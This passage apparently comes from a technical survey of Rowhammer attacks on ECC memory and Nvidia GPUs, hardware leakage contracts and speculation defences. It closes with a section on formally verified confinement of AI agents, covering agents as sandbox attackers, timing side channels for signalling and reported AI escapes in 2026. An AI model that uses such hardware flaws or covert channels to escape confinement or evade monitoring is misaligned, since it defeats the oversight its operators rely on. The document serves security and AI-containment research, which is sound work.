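Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. A toy version would store each bit four times, as 0000 or 1111:

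| What the memory reads | What the hardware does | Result if the original was 0000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 | Right |
| 0011 | Reports an error it can't correct | Detected |
| 0111 | Corrects it to 1111 | Wrong, with no warning |

Real error-correcting codes (ECC) use far fewer check bits, but three flips can still make the data look as if it came from a different original with a single flip. Researchers have defeated ECC on DDR3 memory (ECCploit, 2019) and on DDR4 servers (ECC.fail, 2025), as well as the on-chip version in DDR5. ECC is still useful because an attacker needs several flips in the same small block.

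Newer schemes count activations. Refresh Management (RFM) gives the memory extra time to refresh neighbouring rows when activity is too high. Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) keeps a separate count for every row, so an attacker can't use decoys to push a row out of the tracker. RFM is part of the DDR5 standard, but Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* on studies indicating that processors with DDR5 memory controllers had yet to implement it. Lin, Qu and colleagues think both schemes could stop their attack, though nobody has yet measured the overhead of such defences on GPUs.

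Row counting is the most promising of these defences for verified software, because it could justify the memory rule. Rowhammer cannot break the rule if the hardware always refreshes a row's neighbours before the row's activation count reaches H, the lowest number of activations that can flip a bit. This requires a reliable value for H, but one study that Lin, Qu and colleagues cite found that a chip's susceptibility varies over time. Extra refreshes can also leak information, because other programs can measure the time they take. Researchers have already used RFM as a side channel on GPUs.

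A kernel or hypervisor can also reduce the risk by keeping different programs' data in parts of memory that don't disturb each other. Siloz, from 2023, does this for virtual machines. The idea resembles cache colouring, but the software has to know which addresses are physically close together. Seaborn and Dullien found that manufacturers mostly didn't publish how addresses map to physical locations. On one type of GPU memory, hammering a row flipped bits in a row whose number differed by as much as 15.

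### Bit flips in GPU memory

A graphics processor (GPU) on a separate card has its own memory, which is mostly GDDR6 on Nvidia's workstation cards. In the cloud, several users' programs may take turns on one card, and the card's page tables keep their data apart.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. The flips damaged the weights of neural networks, the numbers that a network learns in training, and reduced the networks' accuracy. A single flip can have a large effect because of how computers store fractions. The common 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which stand for 2⁻¹. Flipping the first of these gives 11110, which stands for 2¹⁵, so the weight becomes 32,768 and can overwhelm the other values that the network adds to it.

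Four more attacks followed in 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues report the flip counts below as averages per memory bank on the A6000 with ECC turned off.

| Attack | Flips per bank | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | What the attacker reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | off | not involved | Another program's neural-network weights |
| GeForge | 2.2 | off | off | Full control of the host |
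| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | off | off | Full control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | off | on | All GPU memory and full control of the host |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | on | on or off, depending on the method | Full control of the host |

GeForge and GDDRHammer changed the GPU's page tables so that the GPU could read and write the host's memory. This works only if no IOMMU restricts the GPU's access, a condition that press reports tended to leave out. In TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*, a co-author of GDDRHammer describes "complete compromise of the machine" without mentioning the IOMMU. The article also gives a higher figure, 129 flips per bank. Sims reports that GDDRHammer's developers found that the RTX 3060 was also vulnerable and recommended turning the IOMMU on.

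The large jump in the last row of the table came from a better access pattern on the same model of card. GDDR6 memory refreshes a small batch of rows at least every 1.9 microseconds, and each row every 32 milliseconds. GPUHammer activated the row next to the victim once per batch, or about 16,800 times between refreshes of the victim. The weakest cells on the tested cards needed 12,300 to 15,800 activations to flip, so GPUHammer could flip only cells with thresholds close to these. GPUThor reached 110,000 activations in the same interval.

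Lin, Qu and colleagues had to stop the GPU from combining repeated requests for the same row into one activation. They also worked out that the memory's TRR defence probably acts only once every 72 batches, which left long gaps for hammering. On the A6000, the time to find a usable flip and take over the GPU's page tables fell from 22 hours to about a minute.

### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

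In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first took over the GPU's own memory. As in CPU attacks, they wanted to flip a bit in a page-table entry so that the entry pointed to another page table. But Nvidia's driver puts its first page tables in a region far from user data, and places new ones among users' pages only when that region is full. Filling the region in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of memory, more than five times what the card has.

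The researchers found a way to fill a region of page tables using only about 1 GB. They kept the GPU's memory almost full and measured how long their allocations took, so they could tell when the driver had created a new region. An allocation took longer if the new region forced other data out to main memory, and the attack used this timing leak to set up the bit flip.

Once an attacker's program controls its page tables, it can read and change everything in the GPU's memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues extracted secret keys from cuPQC, Nvidia's library for quantum-resistant cryptography, and read the weights of a language model. They also reduced neural networks' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering one branch instruction in a mathematical library that the networks use.

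Taking over the host was harder because the IOMMU was on. According to the researchers' account in The Hacker News (2026), the compromised GPU wrote only to the driver's own buffers, which the IOMMU lets it use. Because the driver trusted the data in those buffers, the altered data triggered memory-safety bugs that let the attacker write to kernel memory and open a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine.

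The IOMMU worked correctly, and the attack's last step depended on ordinary software bugs. A driver proven to handle any data from the GPU safely would therefore have stopped the attack from reaching the host this way. On seL4, where drivers run as ordinary processes, the same bugs would expose the driver but not the kernel, provided the IOMMU was set up correctly. Neither measure would protect other users' data on the GPU.

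### Defeating ECC on a GPU

Turning on ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks because they produced so few bit flips. With ECC off, GPUThor produced many more, including 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte block and two cases of three, across four banks on each of four cards. Most of these cases were on the RTX A5000.

Lin, Qu and colleagues could turn on ECC only for the A6000, the one card in their own laboratory. Hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected. As in the toy code, the hardware changed a fourth bit and reported a successful correction. The researchers used this error to gain full control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

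That result is based on one triple flip on one card. But the four banks make up only about 1% of the card's memory, so the rest probably contains more such cells.

Detected errors were also exploitable. After one occurs, Nvidia's system stops all programs on the GPU, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and the corrupted data remains usable until then. The attacker can prepare page tables in advance and take over the host in less than a millisecond. This version of the attack requires the IOMMU to be off, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the address of a particular kernel data structure.

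An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service has an easier task. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each required a reset. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, as one study of cloud systems found, the card is unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. After 18 hours of hammering, one bank had run out of spare rows, and the card reported a failure that qualifies it for replacement under warranty.

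Even so, operators should leave ECC on. The attack on the A6000 takes about a minute without it, but finding suitable cells with ECC on took around four days, which gives an operator time to notice. Nvidia's tools count corrected errors, although the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and attackers can read it too.

ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that turned it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. The provider that rented cards to the GPUThor team didn't let customers turn it on.

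### Cards without known flips, and Nvidia's response

GPUThor caused no flips on several other Nvidia cards, including the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards, which use GDDR6, and the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X. It also failed on the newer Ada-generation workstation cards, although Sims lists them among the affected designs. The A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had no flips either. Nvidia's largest data-centre GPUs use newer versions of HBM, and Lin, Yan and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

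These negative results are encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tested only 1 GB on each card, and they say a more sophisticated hammering pattern may be needed to flip bits. The A6000 looked almost safe in 2025, with two flips per bank, until a better pattern produced more than 14,000. Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 support error correction inside the chip, but DDR5 has that too and Rowhammer attacks still work on it.

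Nvidia responded to GPUHammer on 9 July 2025 by recommending protections such as ECC, according to a news report reproduced in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC turn it on automatically. After learning of GPUBreach in November 2025, Nvidia said it might update its advice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

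Nvidia published new guidance when GPUThor became public in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, summarises it for its members. Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, watching for unexpected errors and resets, and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem.

This advice is sensible but not sufficient, because GPUThor's strongest attack worked with both ECC and the IOMMU on. An operator with one of the four affected cards should therefore not let untrusted programs run GPU code on a machine that holds valuable secrets, even if only one user at a time has access to the card.

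## Contracts that tell software what the hardware may leak

Proofs can handle leaks more easily than bit flips, because a proof can cover any leak listed in its leakage model. But software developers have had to write that list themselves, using published attacks and what they know about processors, and it can be wrong for a particular chip. For example, the proofs about the HACL* library assume that integer multiplication always takes the same time. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that the time can vary on some Arm and older x86 platforms.

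A leakage contract is a part of the processor's specification that sets out, in terms of the ISA, everything the processor may reveal through side channels. Programmers can then keep secrets out of whatever the contract lists without knowing how the caches and predictors work, and hardware designers know exactly what a new optimisation must not reveal. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal framework, and the later work in this section builds on it.

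### What a contract specifies

A contract assigns a sequence of observations to every run of a program in the ISA model. Write contract(P, s) for this sequence when program P starts from state s, and hardware(P, s) for everything an attacker observes on the processor during the same run. In Guarnieri and colleagues' model, the attacker sees at every step which addresses are in the cache, what state the branch predictor is in and which instructions are in progress, but not the data. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program P and all starting states s and t,

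contract(P, s) = contract(P, t) ⟹ hardware(P, s) = hardware(P, t)

Both runs start with the caches and predictors in the same state. The hardware may therefore reveal anything that an observer could work out from the contract's observations, but nothing more. The contract doesn't need to specify how long any instruction takes.

The software developer's task is to show that the observations don't depend on secrets. Together, the two results give

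s ≈ t ⟹ contract(P, s) = contract(P, t) ⟹ hardware(P, s) = hardware(P, t)

where s ≈ t again means that the two states differ only in their secrets. Software developers prove the first implication without a model of the processor's internals, and hardware designers prove the second without knowing which programs will run. The conclusion is noninterference for the program on the actual processor design.

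A contract with fewer observations requires more of the hardware and less of the software. Code that is secure under a contract with many observations stays secure on a processor that satisfies one with fewer, so improving the hardware this way doesn't make old code unsafe. However, no real processor can satisfy a contract with no observations. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke 2026) gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0. This program leaks the bit on any reasonable processor, so software must always prevent some leaks itself.

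### One bounds check under three contracts

Guarnieri and colleagues define several contracts, of which three matter most here.

- **seq-ct** exposes the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access in the correct execution. This is the usual leakage model for constant-time code.
- **seq-arch** also exposes every value that the correct execution loads from memory.
- **spec-ct** exposes branches and addresses, but not loaded values, and includes the wrong direction of each branch, which the model follows for a limited number of steps before it goes back.

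The function g from the section on speculative execution shows the difference between them. Here it is again, with a variant that reads the array before the check:

```
g(i):
    if i < length:             // length is 16
        v := array[i]
        w := table[64 * v]
    return 0

g2(i):
    v := array[i]              // now before the check
    if i < length:
        w := table[64 * v]
    return 0
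```

As before, a secret byte k lies 1,000 bytes after the start of the array, and the attacker calls the function with i = 1000. The table lists the observations under each contract, except the read of length, which is the same in every run.

| Contract | Observations from g(1000) | Observations from g2(1000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seq-ct | Check fails | Address of array[1000]; check fails |
| seq-arch | Check fails | Address of array[1000] and **its value, k**; check fails |
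| spec-ct | Check passes (wrong path); address of array[1000]; **address of table[64 × k]**; check fails | Address of array[1000]; check passes (wrong path); **address of table[64 × k]**; check fails |

Bold type marks the observations that depend on k. A processor that satisfies seq-ct can't leak k through either function. One that satisfies seq-arch protects k in g but may leak it in g2. If a processor satisfies only spec-ct, programmers have to protect both functions themselves, for example with a barrier after the check. Guarnieri and colleagues confirmed these results with an automatic checker on versions of both functions compiled for x86.

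They then used a simplified processor model to prove which contracts different kinds of processor satisfy. A processor that speculates on branches without special defences satisfies spec-ct. One that executes instructions strictly in order, without speculation, satisfies seq-ct but is much slower. Researchers have proposed faster defences that delay only some speculative work, and the ones in the study satisfy seq-arch but not seq-ct.

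One such defence tracks speculatively loaded data and delays any instruction that could leak it. This protects g but not g2, where the processor loads k before it starts to speculate, so the defence doesn't delay the read from the table. Another defence delays every load until the processor has resolved all earlier branches. This stops the leak in g2 too, but a mispredicted path can still branch on a secret already in a register, and the instructions the processor fetches after that branch leave a trace in the instruction cache.

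seq-arch may seem too weak to be useful, since it allows the hardware to reveal every value the program loads. For a sandbox, it is enough. Code that stays within its bounds in the correct execution never loads a value from outside, so no outside value can appear among the observations. On such a processor, a sandbox would need ordinary bounds checks but no speculation barriers. Cryptographic code gets no help from seq-arch, because it has to load the key in order to use it. Manufacturers who adopted one of these defences would remove much of the Spectre risk for services like Cloudflare Workers but would leave cryptographic developers with the same work as before.

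### Proofs about open processor designs

A proof that a processor satisfies a contract requires the processor's full design, so this research uses open-source RISC-V processors. In Reineke's list of the main results, a tool called LeaVe verified contracts for three small cores (DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex), and another, Contract Shadow Logic, verified Sodor-2 and a simple processor that reorders instructions.

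These tools assume that the processor computes correct results, which must be proved separately. Reineke presents a theorem that justifies splitting the proof this way. If the processor implements the ISA correctly, one can read the contract's observations from the instructions the processor completes, and a proof about those observations is equivalent to a proof of the full property.

Writing the contract also takes time and a detailed knowledge of the processor. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025) automated this step with LeaSyn, a tool described in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*. The user supplies a list of possible observations, and LeaSyn chooses from it. Their example processor takes 32 cycles to execute a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Loading a constant into a register always takes one cycle.

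1. LeaSyn simulates pairs of short programs and records which pairs differ in timing. Suppose that none of these tests divides by 0 or 1. The only difference is then between a division and a constant load, so LeaSyn proposes a contract that exposes when constant loads occur.
2. An automatic checker looks for a leak that the contract misses, within a limited number of cycles. It finds that division by 0 and division by 5 take different times.
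3. LeaSyn adds this pair to its tests and proposes a contract that exposes the divisor.
4. When the checker finds no more counterexamples, LeaSyn uses LeaVe to prove the contract for runs of any length.

The final contract covers every leak but is more cautious than necessary. It treats division by 7 and division by 8 as distinguishable, although both take 32 cycles. If the user's list also includes the observations "the divisor is 0" and "the divisor is 1", LeaSyn can find a tighter contract. An overcautious contract rules out harmless programs. In the extreme case, a contract that exposes every operand of every instruction is true of this processor but forbids all computation on secrets.

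LeaSyn produced proven contracts for six processors from three families, each in less than 48 hours. The proofs assume an attacker who sees only when each instruction completes. Reineke reports that another tool, VeloCT, can handle BOOM, a larger core that reorders instructions, but produces only a list of instructions that are safe to use with secrets. The list leaves out all branches and memory accesses, even those that use public data, so on its own it isn't much use for writing real programs.

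### Granite: one theorem for program and processor

Lau and colleagues went further with Granite, a method for proving functional correctness and the absence of timing leaks together. They applied it to a pipelined processor that implements a few RISC-V instructions and has branch prediction, interrupts and I/O. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proof, which covers the register-transfer-level design, the description that tools use to generate the circuit.

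The contract is the constant-time one, which here also exposes the inputs of instructions whose timing varies. In simplified form, the theorem states that some function f exists for which

timing = f(public inputs, public data, contract observations)

in every run. As in the argument for time protection, f can remain unknown, so the same specification allows many different designs. Lau and colleagues also specify and prove components separately. For instance, the specification of one multiplier allows its timing to depend on whether either number is zero, but on nothing else about them.

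Interrupts made the specification difficult. An ISA typically gives the processor some choice about which instruction to finish before handling an interrupt. A badly designed processor could handle the interrupt immediately if a secret bit is 1 and wait if it is 0. The specification permits both choices, so an ordinary refinement proof would accept this design even though it leaks the bit. Murray and colleagues had to remove open choices from seL4's specification for the same reason. Granite leaves the choice to the hardware designer but requires that it depend only on public information.

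To connect the processor to software, Lau and colleagues wrote a program analysis and proved that any program it accepts is constant-time. They ran the analysis on an implementation of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, compiled with standard RISC-V tools. They then combined the proofs into a single theorem about the program's cycle-by-cycle behavior on this processor. The contract doesn't appear in the theorem, so a mistake in the contract can't make the theorem misleading. Users still have to trust the statement of the theorem and the proof assistant.

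This is strong evidence that dividing the work between hardware and software is practical, at least for a simple processor. The design runs one hardware thread and can't modify its program while running, which rules out JIT compilers. Lau and colleagues also say it isn't clear how to extend the method to designs whose parts run on separate clocks. The result is still far from covering server processors, which have many cores and far more elaborate speculation.

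### Testing closed processors with Revizor

Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish the designs of their commercial processors, so outsiders can't prove contracts for them. Reineke thinks these processors are probably also too complex for the manufacturers themselves to verify with current methods. Researchers therefore test finished chips with fuzzers, which generate large numbers of test programs.

Revizor is a fuzzer designed for contracts that include speculation. It looks for a program and a pair of inputs for which the contract's observations are equal but an attacker's measurements on the chip differ. Any such pair shows the processor violates the contract. For example, calling g(1000) with two different values of k would reveal a violation of seq-ct, because the contract's observations are the same but the cache traces differ.

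According to Reineke, Revizor can find several known kinds of speculative leak, including Spectre, without human guidance. A later version skips test programs that cause no visible speculation and generates only inputs whose contract observations match. With these changes, it found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Another group adapted the method to exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program, such as an attempt to read forbidden memory. They started with a simple contract and extended it whenever a test revealed a leak it didn't cover. This led them to three more vulnerabilities. A similar tool, Scam-V, found a leak linked to speculation in Arm's Cortex-A53.

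Testing can refute a contract but can't prove that it holds. In the division example, a fuzzer that chose 32-bit divisors uniformly at random would divide by 0 or 1 in only about one test in two billion. Testers can include such special values on purpose, but only if they suspect that those values matter. A fuzzer also detects only the effects it measures. The original Scam-V, for instance, compares the contents of the data cache at the end of each run, so it can't find a leak that leaves those contents unchanged. Some leaks also need conditions that a short test program is unlikely to create. TONTOU, for example, requires an interrupt to arrive within a two-instruction gap.

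Manufacturers offer partial guarantees, such as the DIT and DOIT modes described earlier. RISC-V has similar extensions called Zkt and Zvkt, which are always active on processors that support them. Reineke says expressing these guarantees precisely as leakage contracts is still an open problem, partly because the guarantees don't cover speculation.

### Hardening a program against speculation

Granite's processor satisfies the constant-time contract despite its branch prediction. Most people have to use processors that don't satisfy it, so their compilers must add the protection. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a defence previously called SpecIBT, does this for mispredicted branches, indirect calls and returns.

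Triosecuris builds on speculative load hardening, in which the program keeps a flag that records whether the processor has mispredicted a branch. If the flag is set, the program zeroes memory addresses and other values that might leak. It updates the flag with ordinary arithmetic, which the processor doesn't predict. The technique can fail when a mispredicted indirect call lands beyond the code that sets the flag. Masks in the GraalVM engine failed in the same way.

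To prevent this, Triosecuris relies on Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), which stops an indirect call unless it lands on a specially marked instruction. The compiler puts these marks at the start of each function and adds a check there:

1. Before an indirect call, the program stores the intended destination in a reserved register.
2. The processor may predict the wrong function, but CET ensures that execution starts at a marked entry point.
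3. The code at the entry point compares its own address with the reserved register and sets the flag if they differ.
4. While the flag is set, the program replaces the values that might leak with zero.

In a correct execution, the comparison always succeeds. Earlier defences based on CET checked only whether the destination was in a set of permitted functions, so an attacker could still redirect a call to the wrong function in that set. Triosecuris checks for the exact destination and protects returns with a similar comparison after each call.

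The machine-checked theorem compares the hardened program with the original. Write P* for the hardened version of P, and let d be any sequence of predictions that an attacker might cause. For all starting states s and t,

trace(P, s) = trace(P, t) ⟹ trace(P*, s, d) = trace(P*, t, d)

The trace on the left comes from the original program without speculation, and the one on the right includes mispredicted paths. Speculation therefore reveals nothing that the original program didn't already reveal, whether or not the program is constant-time. A program that leaks one secret through a branch still leaks it, but speculation won't expose any others.

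The proof takes about 6,800 lines of Rocq. Baumann and colleagues also wrote about 2,500 lines of automated tests, which found a flaw before they began the proof. During misprediction, the masking could make the program compare a number with the address of a function. The result was undefined, so a later stage of compilation could have introduced a leak. They fixed this by changing how the model treats undefined results.

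The Triosecuris proof covers only translation between small model languages, including a final step to simplified machine code. Nobody has added it to a real compiler such as LLVM or measured how much it slows programs down. The end-to-end result also excludes runs with undefined behaviour, such as those in which a program calls an ordinary number as if it were a function.

The theorem also assumes that CET blocks unmarked destinations even during speculation. Intel has confirmed that this works on some current processors and says it is the long-term aim. The theorem further assumes that the system switches off one method of predicting returns, that the kernel clears the return stack buffer when it switches between processes, and that only call instructions add addresses to that buffer. The last assumption needs checking for each chip, because the Inception attack planted false addresses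 in the buffer on AMD processors. A verified hardware contract would turn such assumptions into theorems, but no Intel processor has one.

### Patches, power and faults

Even a proven contract covers only the modelled processor and attacker. Guarnieri and colleagues modelled a single thread on a simple three-stage pipeline that speculates only on conditional branches. They explain how to extend the contracts to indirect jumps and returns, but a contract for a processor vulnerable to Meltdown would have to expose large parts of memory, and hardly any program could then protect its secrets.

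A proof applies to one version of a design, but manufacturers can change a processor's behaviour with patches after sale. Each of Intel's microcode updates for Spectre in 2018, for example, would have required a new proof, or at least new tests. A published contract for a closed design also depends on the manufacturer's understanding of the design, which can be wrong, as AMD's was about Zen 5.

The proofs described here measure time in clock cycles, so they don't cover Hertzbleed, which exploited changes in the length of a cycle. Granite excludes power consumption, timing differences within a cycle and any attack that requires physical access. Contracts can in principle describe power consumption too. Reineke cites a proof that the small Ibex core is secure against attackers who measure its power consumption, though the researchers had to relate the circuit to the contract by hand.

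Leakage contracts don't address faults, because their observations come from the ISA model, in which faults such as Rowhammer can't happen. A proof that a processor implements its ISA correctly could rule out faults caused by design errors, such as StackWarp, in which AMD's processors sometimes failed to move the stack pointer. Granite includes such a proof, but its processor has only one thread, and StackWarp needs two on the same core.

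### How contracts differ from time protection

In the thesis *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, Lau (2026) distinguishes the problems that time protection and contracts solve. Time protection aims at isolation, which means that programs on a shared machine can't spy on or interfere with each other. Granite's contract provides confidentiality, which means that a program doesn't leak its own secrets, even when it has the machine to itself.

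Suppose a signing service takes longer to reply when a certain bit of its key is 1. Time protection hides the service's cache use from other programs, but the client still sees when the reply arrives. To prevent this leak, the service has to be constant-time and run on a processor that satisfies the matching contract. Suppose instead that a Trojan already holds a secret and deliberately encodes it in the addresses it reads. The contract permits the processor to reveal addresses, so this leak doesn't violate it. To stop the Trojan, the system has to partition the caches or reset them before anyone else can measure them.

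Time protection needs hardware that lets the system partition or reset shared state. Individual instructions can reveal anything, as long as no other program can observe it. A contract doesn't require partitions or resets, but it has to account for what every instruction may reveal.

Lau's thesis includes a second method, MTIsolation, which proves isolation in the hardware. Its specification describes a set of disconnected machines, and the proof shows that programs on the shared processor behave as if each ran on its own machine. Lau applied it to a multicore RISC-V processor. Unlike measurement, this method doesn't require anyone to guess where a leak might be. A proof of isolation can't succeed while any leak remains, even one through obscure components like those that Wistoff and colleagues found when they tested fence.t.

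An operator who runs cryptographic code next to untrusted programs needs both properties. If the only concern is that untrusted code might pass on data it already has, isolation matters more, because its author has no reason to follow constant-time rules.

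## Software proofs as protection for AI systems

Several groups of researchers want to use formal proofs to limit what AI systems can do. Some would verify only the software that confines an AI system. Others also hope to prove facts about the system's effects on the physical world. All of these plans depend on hardware, because the AI system and the software that confines it both run on chips.

### Proposals that rest on proof

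In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that no AI system, however intelligent, can do something that is provably impossible. They proposed that each powerful AI program carry a proof that it obeys a set of rules, and that specially designed hardware refuse to run a program without a valid proof. They wanted similar checks in drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories.

Google's Native Client also checked programs before running them, and a Rowhammer exploit escaped from it by changing a program after the check. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would have to prevent such changes, so its designers would need guarantees about memory cells as well as logic circuits.

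*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) sets out a broader approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model or a limit on the probability that it fails to.

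Some researchers compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. These researchers argue that testing alone can't provide similar assurance for AI, especially if an adversary is searching for failures that the testers missed.

Their definition requires the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the danger where feasible. If the specification forbids leaking secrets, the model therefore has to include side channels. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and that the model is wrong with probability δ. Then

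P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit is just over 1%. Reducing ε to one in a billion hardly changes the limit. Given how many hardware flaws researchers found in 2025 and 2026, a very small δ is hard to justify for a server that runs untrusted code.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts to set priorities for the field. Formal verification came ninth in importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The suggested projects are more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. For example, verified network equipment could guarantee that an AI agent sends out no more than a set amount of data, and verified mechanisms for sharing resources could limit how fast information passes between agents. The paper discloses that Gekker and three co-authors work for, or helped found,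 companies that could profit from its recommendations.

On current hardware, limiting how fast data leaks is a more realistic goal than proving that nothing leaks. Verified network equipment could enforce such a limit, but it would count only the data it forwards. An AI agent could still signal through the timing of its messages unless the proof also covers timing.

Moon and Varshney (2026) proved in *Containment Verification* that the software layer through which an AI agent acts allows only effects that comply with a stated policy, whatever action the agent requests through it. The theorem does not cover side channels, timing or hardware faults.

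### What critics and proponents dispute

Toby Murray led the 2013 information-flow proof for seL4 and later wrote about the limits of such proofs. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish deductive statements, which follow from axioms, from inductive statements, which people infer from observation. A proof about a kernel is deductive, but the claim that a particular computer is secure is inductive. A Rowhammer attack on a verified system therefore leaves the proof valid but gives the system's owner a good reason to stop trusting the machine.

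Proofs have been called "an especially brittle form of assurance" because operators have to restrict how they use a system to keep the proofs' assumptions true. The seL4 confidentiality proof, for instance, requires a fixed schedule and almost all interrupts to be disabled. "Brittle" is a fair description for memory faults, after which none of the kernel's guarantees apply, but it is too strong for leaks, since a cache-timing attack leaves seL4's integrity proof intact.

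Checking the assumptions is also difficult. Murray and van Oorschot describe an isolation proof for an Arm instruction set whose manual lists some results as "UNKNOWN", meaning they can change from moment to moment. The formal model used one fixed value for all of them, so someone could have proved that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false on real chips. The discrepancy probably didn't matter for the isolation proof, but to notice it, someone had to read about 7,000 lines of definitions closely. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

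Few users will do this work, and many misunderstand what a proof offers. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's website explains that the proofs do not guarantee this.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar complaint about AI safety research in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several, but says many papers claim too much for it.

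A more basic objection to the plans to prove facts about the physical world is that nobody has a precise enough model of it. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the design had no errors for any permitted input, but not that the rover would land safely. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so predicting the effects of a new virus from first principles is not feasible.

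Proponents don't always need such a simulation. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could accept only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove, without modelling the human body, that the machine follows this rule. However, it would refuse many harmless sequences, and biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

Proponents also reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is weak evidence about the future, because AI is reducing the work that proofs take and making attackers more capable. There is some evidence that proofs are taking less work. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain that took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, which would leave about one working day for a person. This is a guess, but it is consistent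 with the four weeks that AI agents took to write and verify the SafeJIT JavaScript engine.

Another of their arguments uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the axioms describe a real computer. A machine whose memory changes without a write isn't a model of the usual axioms, so a proof from them doesn't apply to it.

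The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Tegmark helped to write, distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. AI agents can reduce the effort that verification takes, but people still have to decide what the specification should require and check whether the hardware behaves as assumed.

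A tester used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and an automatic testing tool to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs. The test found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was in the code for reading archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file listed as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes) could crash the program when it tried to reserve the memory. The other bug was in the C++ software that runs Lean programs. The proofs assume that this software is correct.

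Proponents of software proofs have the better argument about software that confines AI agents, because its behaviour can be specified precisely and bugs in it are common. Critics are right that nobody can yet prove much about an AI system's effects on people or other living things. Even for confinement software, a proof helps only as far as the hardware behaves as modelled, which depends on what the attacker can do.

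### Three attackers

| Attacker | What the attacker wants | Assumption at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent running code in a sandbox | Secrets on the machine, or control of it | Code inside the sandbox can't read or change anything outside it through the hardware |
| Another customer of the same service | Prompts or model weights | The processor, GPU and server software keep customers apart |
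| The operator of the host | Prompts, model weights or keys | The machine is genuine and matches the model in the proof |

The agent can already run code on the machine, which is the main requirement for most hardware attacks. Gekker and colleagues compare agents to employees, because they have access to internal systems, and to outside attackers, because they can act on a large scale. The defence is the same whether an agent turns against its host because someone has manipulated its instructions or because it has developed goals of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the AI escapes they disclosed in 2026 to software flaws and misconfiguration, and neither has reported one that used a hardware flaw.

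An attacker who is another customer may have access to the hardware only through a service. If the service lets customers run their own programs on shared processors or GPUs, the attacks on sandboxes, virtual machines and GPU memory all apply. If it only answers prompts, the attacker can still measure how long the answers take.

A proof about the software gives a remote customer little protection against the operator of the host, who controls the hypervisor and can open the server. The customer depends on attestation to know what is running, and researchers forged attestation reports in 2025 and 2026. An AI company that runs its models in its own data centre is the operator, so it doesn't have to defend them against a separate one, but it still has to consider dishonest employees and intruders. Gekker and colleagues note that such a company can also inspect its agents' network traffic, which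 would be unacceptable in a data centre that serves many customers.

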